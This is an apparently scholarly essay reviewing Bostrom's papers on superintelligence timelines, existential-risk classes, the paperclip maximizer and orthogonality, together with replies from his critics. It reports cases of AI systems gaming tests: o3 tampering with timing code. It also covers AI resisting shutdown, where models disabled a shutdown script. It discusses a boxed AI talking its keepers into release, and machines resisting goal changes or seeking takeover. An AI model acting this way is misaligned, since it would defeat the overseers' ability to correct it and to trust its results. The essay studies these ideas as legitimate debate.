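The idea of a single "human level" has held up less well. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec expected robots to acquire perception and movement first, then learning and a model of the world, and human-like reasoning only in the 2030s. By late 2026, AI systems could prove new theorems, write software and converse in dozens of languages, while robots still struggled with ordinary housework. AI systems also wrote far faster than people while still falling short of them at other tasks. Bostrom's paper does not specify when the feedback would begin if abilities developed this unevenly. It might begin early, because AI research consists largely of programming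 and mathematics.

No system had clearly met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence by then. The definition includes general wisdom and social skills, which are much harder to test than mathematics.

### Building it without a guarantee

Bostrom then asked whether people would choose to build a superintelligence once they could. He was confident that they would go at least as far as human-level AI, because each improvement would bring profits, better medicines or military advantages, and there was no natural place to stop. He thought strong political opposition was possible beyond that point, since people might see superintelligence as a threat to human survival. He called it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that such a machine would be obedient or at least harmless, and he took up this question in later papers.

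Bostrom predicted that people would build superintelligent machines if they could guarantee that the machines would never harm humans, and that without such a guarantee "they will probably be created nevertheless". He argued that some people would not mind if machines gradually replaced humans. Others would want profit, knowledge or the abilities such machines might give them, and he thought these motives might be too strong for any collective ban to succeed. In the 1997 version he also mentioned the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who feared a great war between "cosmists", who wanted to build superior machines, and "terras", who wanted to prevent it.

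This prediction has held up so far. Several large companies openly aim to build superintelligence, and none can guarantee it would be harmless. Their reasons include the profits and abilities Bostrom listed. But governments have not yet had to decide whether to permit a machine that plainly surpasses everyone, so his claim that a ban would probably fail is still untested.

### The postscripts

Bostrom added four postscripts to the paper. In October 1998 he reported that the US government had ordered a machine capable of 10^13 ops for 2000, in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he wrote that hardware was advancing somewhat faster than expected, citing IBM's plan for a computer with more than 10^15 ops in about 2005. In October 2005 he reported that the record was about a quarter of that speed.

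In the 2005 postscript he also discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in much greater biological detail than he had assumed, using a computer with 2.28×10^13 ops. He calculated that simulating a whole brain in this detail would need about 2×10^19 ops. The 10^11 neurons he had used in the paper would give a figure ten times higher, so he may have counted only the cortex. He saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

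In the last postscript, dated March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that someone could make an opposing case. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent. Until then he had given dates for the hardware and a guess for the neuroscience, but no overall probability. A reader of the original abstract could easily have taken 2033 for his prediction.

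Superintelligence may still arrive by 2033, which would make the date in the abstract right. That would not validate the neuroscience Bostrom relied on for his software forecast. His extrapolation of computing power would deserve more of the credit, because the learning method he underrated needed faster computers as much as the one he preferred.

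## Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks

In his paper on timelines, Bostrom mentioned only briefly that people might see superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In *Existential Risks*, he considered that threat alongside many others. He presented an early version in April 2001 to a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology, and published the paper in 2002. In it, he complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. Unlike Leslie, he began by defining the kind of disaster he meant.

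### Scope and intensity

Bostrom sorts risks by scope, which is how many people they affect, and by intensity, which is how badly they affect each person.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or permanently prevents them from living the sort of life they want. Examples include a life sentence in prison for one person and permanent enslavement for a people. The bottom right-hand cell therefore includes outcomes other than extinction.

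Bostrom's third dimension of risk is subjective probability. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the bomb's designers worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead did not know that. He does not count a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, because it might destroy whole cities but would not end humanity's prospects.

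Taken literally, the grid is too broad. It would classify ageing as an existential risk, because ageing kills everyone alive and is therefore global and terminal, even though humanity carries on. Bostrom partly guarded against this by saying that a global risk affects humankind "and our successors". In a 2008 version of the grid, reproduced in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015), he explicitly required an existential risk to be "transgenerational", meaning that it affects every generation that could come to exist.

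### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers disasters that some people survive. The word "permanently" excludes a worldwide dark age that eventually ends or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. Bostrom calls such events horrible, but humanity could recover from them.

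He then divides existential risks into four classes, according to how far humanity gets towards a posthuman society before things go wrong.

| Class | What happens | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Someone deliberately releases self-copying nanomachines; an all-out nuclear war |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never become posthuman | A world government stops technical progress for good; civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild because the easily mined coal, oil and ores are gone |
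| Shriek | A posthuman society arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | One upload seizes power; a small group imposes its values on the world |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value | Evolution eliminates the activities we care about; hostile aliens slowly conquer our descendants |

The names come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper", and from the title of a book on relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

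Bostrom ranked the eleven bangs roughly by probability, though only as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, asteroids tenth and runaway global warming last. He ranked nanotechnology first because he expected a bacterium-sized machine that could feed on organic matter and copy itself to be easier to build than a worldwide defence against it. Such a machine would also need no rare materials or large factories that inspectors could find. Nobody has built one in the quarter-century since, so this part of the ranking looks dated. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, but gave shrieks a "substantial probability".

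### What the definition adds to a list

Bostrom's four classes contain 23 entries, four of which are catch-alls for unforeseen risks. He used his definition to exclude supernovae, supervolcanoes, air pollution and a gradual loss of fertility, which he thought were too unlikely to cause a disaster that was both global and terminal. To argue that supervolcanoes belong on the list, someone would have to show that an eruption could kill everyone or prevent the survivors from ever recovering.

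The definition also covered dangers other than extinction, such as a permanent global tyranny that left many people alive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) rejects defining existential catastrophe as extinction because it is too narrow to include such cases. She adds the example of climate damage that permanently leaves the Earth able to support far fewer people, without making the species die out any sooner.

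Grouping existential risks into one category allowed Bostrom to estimate their combined probability, which he put at no less than 25 per cent. It also allowed him to explain why societies handle them badly. People learned to deal with floods and epidemics by trial and error, but that method does not work for a disaster that leaves no second chance. A country that pays to track asteroids also protects every other country and all future generations, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

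Under this definition, conscious machines that replaced humans and flourished would count as survivors. Greaves likewise argues that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if its successors share the qualities that make human lives matter. But she requires life to be both intelligent and *sentient*, whereas Bostrom's definition mentions only intelligence. Machines that felt nothing might therefore count as surviving intelligent life under the first half of his definition. He could exclude them only by arguing that a world without feeling had lost its potential, which requires a view about what that potential is.

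### Machine intelligence in the four classes

Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, after the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in and before engineered germs. In his example, someone tells the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom describes the error as promoting a subgoal to a supergoal. The person wanted the answer as a means to something else, and only if people were still alive to use it. The machine's final goal is the answer itself, so it has no reason to spare anything that could help with the calculation.

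Bostrom's example shows how well-meaning makers could produce a dangerous machine, which Leslie had not explained. Bostrom assumes, without arguing for it in the paper, that the machine's intellectual advantage would give it enough power to carry out its plan.

The example also fits Bostrom's classes awkwardly. The calculator is intelligent and comes from Earth, so if it counts as life, intelligent life has not died out and the example is not a bang. Bostrom also lists a flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, where it takes over and pursues its faulty goals, but he doesn't explain how the two cases differ.

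Bostrom's other two shrieks could happen without a programming error. In one, uploads arrive before artificial intelligence, and one upload sets off the intelligence explosion Good described by improving itself. If this happens quickly, a single mind becomes superhuman while everyone else stays roughly the same, and it may stop others from uploading. The future then depends on what one selfish person wants. Bostrom's upload is dangerous because it has no competitors, whereas Hanson had imagined so many uploads competing for work that no group of them could keep wages up.

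In the remaining shriek, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The machine does exactly what the group wants, and everyone else has to live with the group's values. This disaster could therefore happen even if programmers completely solved the technical problem.

Bostrom describes a crunch involving machines only in a footnote, where he says a superintelligence might hold humanity back forever while being too limited to count as posthuman. He calls this a possible "whimper", but he attached the note to his list of crunches, and the scenario fits only there. In another footnote he dismisses as extremely improbable the scenario most familiar from films, a conventional war in which robots of roughly human ability exterminate people.

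### Evolution among copied minds

The whimper that most concerned Bostrom needs no accident and no villain. He sets out the reasoning in an appendix, which he calls a suggestive narrative and not a proof. It can be condensed to six steps:

1. Evolution does not always lead to richer forms of life. That it once produced humans is weak evidence, because nobody would be here to discuss the cases in which it did not.
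2. Human evolution is slow because a generation takes at least fifteen years. Uploads and other machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves at will.
3. Minds that spend resources on things that earn nothing, whom Bostrom calls hobbyists, have less left over for growth.
4. The most productive way of life may include nothing we value, and perhaps not even consciousness.
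5. Hobbyists therefore own a shrinking share of the world, and if nobody protects their property they may die out.
6. Societies could prevent this by taxing everyone else in favour of hobbyists, but only if no rival society refuses to do the same.

If hobbyists and pure workers begin with equal wealth, and the hobbyists' wealth grows by 2 per cent a year and the workers' by 3, the hobbyists own 27 per cent of the total after a century. After five centuries they own less than 1 per cent, although they are about 20,000 times richer than when they started. This might be tolerable for them if their property rights were secure, but Bostrom doubted that anyone could enforce such rights across interstellar distances.

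Bostrom argues that play evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, and that nobody can guarantee it will be useful to machines. This is his answer to the objection that competition cannot be so hostile to play, music and friendship, since evolution gave them to humans. Hanson's view that friendship and leisure help people work well gives some reason for hope, but only as long as workers resemble people.

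Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single independent agent at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and many different groups could live freely within it. With no rivals, it could tax the workers without being outcompeted. He thought the choice might come long before the damage, since a race to colonise space could be impossible to stop once begun. Hanson had argued in 1998 that such a race would favour colonists who put all their resources into sending out more colonists.

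A government strong enough to stop this kind of evolution could also make its own mistakes permanent. Bostrom lists a misguided world government among the crunches and a repressive one among the shrieks. A singleton therefore replaces one existential risk with others, and is an improvement only if its founders have good values or allow bad ones to be corrected.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

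Bostrom doubted that governments could ban a profitable technology completely. A ban on ozone-destroying gases can succeed despite some violations, but a single violation of a ban on self-copying machines might kill everyone. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, he argued that governments should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay work on biological weapons for as long as possible.

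He therefore wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and an adequate defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would help a great deal if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading instead of artificial intelligence.

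The argument is easiest to assess with invented numbers. Suppose each technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential disaster when it arrives, and a safe superintelligence would reduce the danger from nanotechnology to 2 per cent.

- If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent.
- If superintelligence comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.98 = 78 per cent.

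The order in which superintelligence and nanotechnology arrive matters even though humanity faces both dangers either way. But the calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people rush to build it and its risk rises from 20 to 35 per cent, the advantage of developing it first disappears. Bostrom wrote that "getting superintelligence early is desirable", but his argument about order supports only getting it before nanotechnology. Delaying nanotechnology would produce the same order and leave more time to make superintelligence safe.

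His critics doubt that anyone could carry out such a policy. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) ask how scholars can tell decades in advance which unbuilt technologies will be risky, and why adjusting the speed of many connected technologies should be easier than banning a few. They point to a 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification, which followed a US attempt to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War and seems to have curtailed research.

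The example shows that states can give up a technology, but Bostrom's doubts were about technologies that promise large profits, and weather weapons never did. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to, since he too wanted to delay the dangerous technologies. By 2026 AI had advanced enormously and nobody had built a general nanotechnological assembler. This was the order he had hoped for, though no government had planned it.

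### Force against a country that refuses

Bostrom's most controversial proposal also starts from nanotechnology. Suppose a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a device that can make a wide range of objects with atomic precision. Plans for destructive self-copying machines are already on the internet, a reliable defence is much harder to build, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers of their own. Bostrom argues that countries must then limit and monitor the technology until a defence exists. If a country refuses, the others should try persuasion, then pressure, and, as a last resort, force or the threat of force.

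Bostrom argues that merely deciding to develop the technology without adequate regulation is an act of aggression, because it endangers the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would. He says the attack should be no larger than necessary, and that it may be right to compensate the people of the country attacked. He wants the public to accept the principle in advance, because a democracy that waited for proof of the danger might be destroyed by it.

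Cremer and Kemp see a clear danger in basing such authoritative advice on a speculative thought experiment. Governments have often used threats to take powers that they later kept. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it became a basis for wide surveillance. The nuclear threat led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, suggests that several powers might each claim a different emergency and attack whomever they blamed for it.

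Bostrom's argument is strong within his scenario. If doing nothing would probably kill everyone, including the people of the country that refuses, respect for its borders is a poor reason to do nothing. But he stipulates facts that a real government would have to establish. In 2003, the year after he published the paper, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, citing weapons programmes that inspectors later could not find. His conditions limit how much force a state may use and when it may start, but they include no independent check on whether the state is right about the danger.

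### Must humanity become posthuman?

Bostrom defines a crunch as a failure to become posthuman. Cremer and Kemp object that this definition would count it as a disaster if people lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major new technology. They doubt that many people would put such a future in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Transhumanists are also an unusual group to represent humanity. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the transhumanist association Bostrom co-founded, 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

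*Endgame Philosophy* makes a similar complaint about maxipok, Bostrom's rule of aiming for an "okay outcome". Remaining human sounds okay, but his scheme counts it as a failure. By contrast, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies calls his concept "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he treats risk as a threat.

Bostrom can answer that his definition of existential risk does not mention posthumans. Someone who hopes for a billion years of village life could accept the definition, count that future as fulfilling humanity's potential, and redefine the four classes to match. Bostrom also thought that, for the time being, crunches should not dominate planning.

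This answer works for the definition but not for some of the conclusions Bostrom draws from the classes. He writes that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risk would be "nil", because never developing it would itself be an existential disaster. This claim is true only because of how he defines the terms, so it is not evidence that a society which gave up dangerous research would be worse off. Someone who rejects the posthuman ideal has no reason to accept the claim.

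### How much potential, and whose?

The definition depends on the word "potential", which Bostrom leaves undefined. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an online essay, asks how much potential must be lost before the loss is existential, and whether the loss has to come from a single event. The evolutionary whimper is a long decline without such an event.

Bostrom recognized that it is hard to decide which futures would be good. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman society in eighty years would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone alive today would have died first. The 150,000 deaths that occur every day would already be part of that disaster. Bostrom left open whether this view is right. He also acknowledged that his category of "bangs" assumes that being alive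 is not worse than never existing. He wrote that if Schopenhauer was right about life, collective suicide should not count as a disaster.

Greaves shows how much depends on such judgements. If the value of the future is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is an enormous loss. People who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness may disagree, but would probably still count a permanent worldwide tyranny as a catastrophe.

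Greaves also finds a problem with permanence. Someone living under a new world dictatorship cannot know whether it will last forever, so they cannot know whether an existential catastrophe has happened. And if only the actual loss matters, helping a stranger across the road could count as an existential catastrophe if a series of unlikely events led from it to a dictatorship a century later. Greaves prefers to define a catastrophe by the loss of *expected* value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, a dictatorship that will probably last is a catastrophe from the start, while helping the stranger is not. She argues that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value. This makes the term more precise, but people still need a theory of value to apply it.

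### Ripples on the sea

Bostrom wrote that for humankind as a whole, the worst disasters of the past, including both world wars, the Black Death and AIDS, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". They had not, he wrote, significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness, or decided the long-term fate of the species.

*Endgame Philosophy* condemns this as callous and objects to the exclusion of genocide from the category. People who commit genocide try to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human, which looks much like curtailing its potential. The chapter also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that others fear from climate change.

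The criticism that the category of existential risk belittles other losses rests partly on a misunderstanding of what the category is for. A separate term for the loss of everyone's future need not belittle other losses, just as a word for murder does not belittle assault. Bostrom classes genocide as terminal, says that an endurable risk can still be unacceptable, and counts a genocidal regime that ruled the world forever as an existential disaster.

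Bostrom's sentence about ripples is harder to defend because it makes a factual claim that he does not support. Cremer and Kemp say that whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's course is one of the great unanswered questions of history. If the Black Death or the Second World War did change it, nobody knows how to measure the change.

They also object to judging separately whether each danger could wipe out humanity, because a disaster that is survivable on its own may leave people unable to cope with the next. Bostrom allowed for this in places, as when he warned that survivors of a collapse might lack the fuel and ores to rebuild. But global warming appears among his bangs only in its most extreme form, a runaway process like the one that may have happened on Venus. Warming that led to nuclear war by causing famines would have no entry of its own.

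### The 2013 revision

Bostrom revised the scheme in 2013. The new definition counts extinction only if it is premature, and it specifies that the potential at stake is the potential for desirable development. "Premature" excludes extinction in the distant future, when the universe can no longer support life, an ending he had said in 2002 might be the best we can hope for. Cremer and Kemp set out the new classes, which correspond roughly to the old ones.

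| 2002 | 2013 | What happens in the 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity |
| Crunch | Stagnation | Civilisation collapses for good, collapses repeatedly, or stops advancing |
| Shriek | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is flawed beyond repair |
| Whimper | Ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity but then loses its prospects |

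The new names are much easier to remember, but the larger change is that "technological maturity" has replaced the posthuman stage as the dividing line. The term means having the technology for close to the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". This standard at least concerns capability rather than what kind of beings people should become, but a civilisation that stops advancing still counts as a disaster. Bostrom also wrote that if humanity could never transform its biological nature, this might itself be an existential catastrophe, so the posthuman ideal remained.

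The philosopher Toby Ord tried to remove it in *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He proposed that people first make themselves safe and then take as long as they need to decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect a potential without knowing what it consists of, though they accept that almost everyone would want to avoid a nuclear winter or a large asteroid. They would have scientists study extinction and global catastrophe separately, and leave philosophers and the public to debate which futures are good.

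This would make the science less dependent on one group's ideals, and the study of asteroids and germs would lose little. It suits superintelligence less well, because a machine that killed everyone would belong to the study of extinction, but whether a world run by the machine's owners was a disaster would depend on what they did.

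## Bostrom's papers on what a superintelligence would want

Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included one short entry on a badly programmed superintelligence. Two brief papers published the following year supplied much of the argument missing from that entry. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) argued that computers might well match human intelligence within half a century. He wrote the paper in 1999, and the journal *Futures* published it in 2003 with comments from five critics.

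### Fifty years and four consequences

Bostrom divided the problem into three parts. He called connecting computers to their surroundings trivial, because cameras, speakers and robot arms already did it. For hardware, he repeated his 1998 forecast with a slower doubling time of two years. For software, he suggested either copying the brain's learning methods, as in 1998, or uploading a particular brain.

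Bostrom argued that nobody had grounds to rule out human-level AI by 2050, so anyone who described the world of 2050 without it was making a big assumption. He did not predict that it would arrive by then. When he later summarised the paper, he said that the prospect deserved "substantial probability", which is a stronger claim, because something can be impossible to rule out and still be unlikely.

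He then drew four consequences:

1. Artificial minds are easy to copy, so there could soon be a great many.
2. Human-level machines soon lead to better ones. If computers double in speed every two years, machines will think over a hundred times as fast as people within fourteen years, even if their software never improves.
3. Other technologies advance faster, because cleverer machines do the research.
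4. The machines may be independent agents that make their own plans. Economists might have to count them as labour instead of capital.

Bostrom added that improvements to AI might become harder and harder to find, and that he saw no clear way to predict whether this would happen. On the fourth point, he said little about what such agents would want. He wrote that if people could control the machines' motives, the machines might become highly capable "slaves", though the word could be misleading if they wanted only to serve.

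### The symposium in *Futures*

In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom answered all five commentators. Ellen Jenkins was most astonished by his remark about cameras and robot arms, which she thought ignored culture, social life and emotion. He replied that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities can develop normal minds on far less information than a computer receives. The success of language models without bodies has since strengthened his case. Bostrom also conceded that the word "outsmart" in the title of his original paper wrongly suggested that the machines would be hostile.

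Jerry Ravetz doubted that machines would keep getting smarter, given how often large computer systems break down. Bostrom answered that the brain works reliably even though its parts are unreliable, so a machine modelled on it could tolerate faults that would stop an ordinary program.

Steve Fuller accepted the forecast but denied that it mattered much. He thought that knowledge changes history when a critical mass of reasonably well-off people can use it, and that Bostrom had not shown that superhuman computers would reach the ordinary middle class. Bostrom replied that copies would be cheap and that even a few machines could transform the world, for example by designing assemblers. Later events support the first point better than the second, since by 2026 anyone with a phone could use a capable AI system.

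Graham Molitor seemed to accept the main claims, but Rakesh Kapoor thought the whole project undesirable. He called AI "value-less and soul-less" and asked what it would do for the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day. Bostrom objected that this standard was too high, since a technology that helped even slightly with one such problem could be hugely valuable. But Kapoor's complaint that AI has no link with human values is close to the starting point of Bostrom's other paper.

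### The paperclip machine

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned readers not to picture a superintelligence as a very clever person. People rarely make willing slaves, but a machine might want nothing except to serve humanity, or nothing except to make paperclips. The paper fills six pages of a conference volume, and only two of its sentences mention paperclips. The argument behind them has five steps:

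1. A superintelligence could have any top goal, including one as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible.
2. Well-meaning programmers could give it such a goal through a big mistake in designing its goal system.
3. The machine would resist any attempt to change the goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.
4. It would be powerful enough to succeed, since it could kill, persuade or obstruct anyone who interfered.
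5. Paperclip factories need matter and space, and the goal gives the machine no reason to leave any for people.

The machine would therefore turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom left readers to infer the fifth step. His 2002 example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator had already shown how a machine could kill everyone while carrying out an innocent request. The paperclip paper added the general claim about motives and a reason why the machine would never reconsider its goal.

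Bostrom also described a subtler failure, in which the machine builds a world that people today might find desirable but that has permanently lost things humans need to flourish.

### A friendly goal, as soon as possible

Bostrom's remedy was to give the machine a philanthropic top goal. He wanted every human, and probably many other sentient creatures, to get a significant share of the benefits. If the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would give someone a very long and very good life, so he thought including everybody was more important than arguing over the division. The programmers would not have to define the goal in detail, because they could ask the machine to estimate how people would judge each outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and greater intelligence.

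This works only if the machine already wants to do what people mean. A paperclip maximizer could understand exactly what its makers intended and still keep making paperclips. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes giving an AI goals that avoid conflict with humans as difficult and perhaps intractable.

Bostrom expected a friendly machine to stay friendly, and a paperclip machine to go on making paperclips, because neither would want to change its goal. Similarly, a person who truly cares about a friend does not want to become someone who would hurt her. Bostrom therefore recommended that programmers give a superintelligence an explicit and clearly identified top goal. But this design protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one, so the programmers would have to get the goal right the first time.

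Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if it is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the gamble anyway. He also repeated his 2002 argument that an early superintelligence could reduce the danger from nanotechnology. But waiting may make the gamble safer. A ten-year delay that added a 2 per cent risk of a nanotechnological disaster would still be worth it if the extra research cut the risk from superintelligence from 20 to 17 per cent. Bostrom was more cautious in his reply to Kapoor, where he left open whether machine intelligence would raise or lower the total risk and said only that it was far from obvious that slowing it down would make it safer.

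### Intelligence and goals

In 2003 Bostrom defended the first step mainly by saying that such a machine seemed "perfectly possible". In 2012 he named the underlying claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept this if intelligence means skill at reaching a given goal. But they argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that general intelligence includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this and stop, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence could not do the same.

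Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine can reflect, but that it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. If something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each leads to. It could also learn that killing everyone violates the Ten Commandments without treating them as binding, as an atheist can. Bostrom had already separated moral knowledge from motive in 2003. He expected a superintelligence to surpass people at moral thinking, but held that its designers would still have to choose its goals.

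Häggström's reply fails if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and that whoever knows them will act on them. He admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Even a perfectly moral machine might not spare humanity. If morality requires maximizing pleasure, the machine would have reason to replace human brains with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

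*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic on other grounds. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This may be true, but those values need not be kind, since a crocodile also learns what it needs to survive.

The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a better objection. It accepts that Bostrom's arguments show that an intelligent machine isn't guaranteed to be moral, but complains that people then treat a theoretical possibility as likely. The 2003 paper is open to this criticism, since Bostrom did not estimate how often programmers would make the fatal mistake. He can answer that a mere possibility justifies great care when everything is at stake, but that answer doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on AI safety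 and how much on vaccines.

### Keeping the first goal

The third step has exceptions even for a machine that cares only about paperclips. Häggström imagines that a stronger machine captures it, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but will make and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. It obeys because that will result in more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, therefore distinguish a strong thesis, on which almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, on which they are compatible in some environments. Häggström's example conflicts only with the strong thesis.

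Bostrom's argument that a machine would protect its top goal may not apply to many machines, because they may not have a single top goal. He saw that the argument need not apply to people, whose drives and ideals compete and who may have no top goal at all. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for the claim that machines will try to preserve themselves, because what helps an agent achieve one of its goals need not help it achieve all of them together. Suppose a machine wants to make paperclips and also wants its owner's approval. Resisting reprogramming would serve the first goal but damage the second. Defenders of Bostrom's argument can reply that the machine would protect its goals as a set, but then nobody can predict whether it will resist without knowing which goals are in the set and how much each one counts.

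Mathematical versions of the argument face a related objection. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that certain agents would avoid being shut down under most rearrangements of their values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that this result tells us little about how an agent with one particular set of values will behave. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more careful claim that a rational paperclip maximizer will want *by default* to stop others from tampering with its goal. This gives programmers good reason to expect resistance from a machine with one simple goal, but weaker reason to expect it from every machine.

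### A decisive lead

Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, since it could plan better than anyone and probably invent weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. He thought even a machine that could only exchange text with its keepers might persuade them to release it. As preliminary evidence, he cited an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, played a confined machine and talked people into letting him out. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so others could not judge how he did it.

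The size of the first machine's lead depends on how fast it improves. In the ethics paper, Bostrom suggested that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days instead of years, in which case a rival one year behind would have no chance. In the *Futures* paper, he also considered slower progress, with computers doubling in speed every two years. At that rate, a rival one year behind would have machines about 70 per cent as fast as the leader's, which is hardly a decisive disadvantage. The economic studies of self-improving AI have not settled which pace is more realistic.

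Fuller returned to the argument in a 2015 essay for the IEET, asking where the cyborgs were in Bostrom's scenario. People who had merged with machines might keep up with the leading AI, but only if they had years to do it. But a flawed goal could be dangerous even if no machine had a lead. If millions of copies of one system do much of the world's work, they all share its flaw, and competition between the firms that use them will not remove it.

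### Goals that nobody chose

In Bostrom's version of the paperclip example, programmers give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky mentioned a similar machine on a mailing list in 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper. According to *paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the website LessWrong, Yudkowsky later explained that he had meant a different failure, in which people give the machine one goal and its internal processes produce another that looks arbitrary to them. This is closer to how AI is now developed, because developers reward a network for good answers during training and cannot simply write a goal into it.

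*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that a system that has learned the wrong goal remains competent, whereas other failures of training may leave it acting at random. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes tampered with the timing code when its task was to make a program run faster. When the testers asked o3 whether the user had wanted this, it answered no. This supports Bostrom's view that a capable system can understand an intention without serving it, but it is not evidence that o3 had one lasting goal.

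*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that for many years nobody knew whether real systems would try to stay active to complete a task. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models had disabled a shutdown script and kept solving mathematics problems. But o3 did so much less often when instructed to allow the shutdown, an instruction that a machine resisting "with all its might" would have ignored.

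## The argument that preventing extinction comes first

Bostrom ended his 2003 paper on machine ethics by urging people to build superintelligence as soon as possible. In another paper that year, he argued that anyone who wants to maximize total happiness should care far more about safety than about speed. The second paper builds on attempts in the early 1980s, in work on nuclear war, to say how much worse extinction would be than any other disaster.

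### A war that kills everyone

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell distinguished two losses in a nuclear war that ended the species. Everyone alive would die, and everyone who might have lived after them would never be born. He admitted that nobody knew whether a nuclear war would cause extinction. But he thought the stake was in effect infinite, and since a fraction of infinity is still infinite, people had no right to run even a small risk. This reasoning makes a 1 per cent chance of extinction as bad as a 90 per cent chance, so it cannot help anyone choose the less dangerous of two policies.

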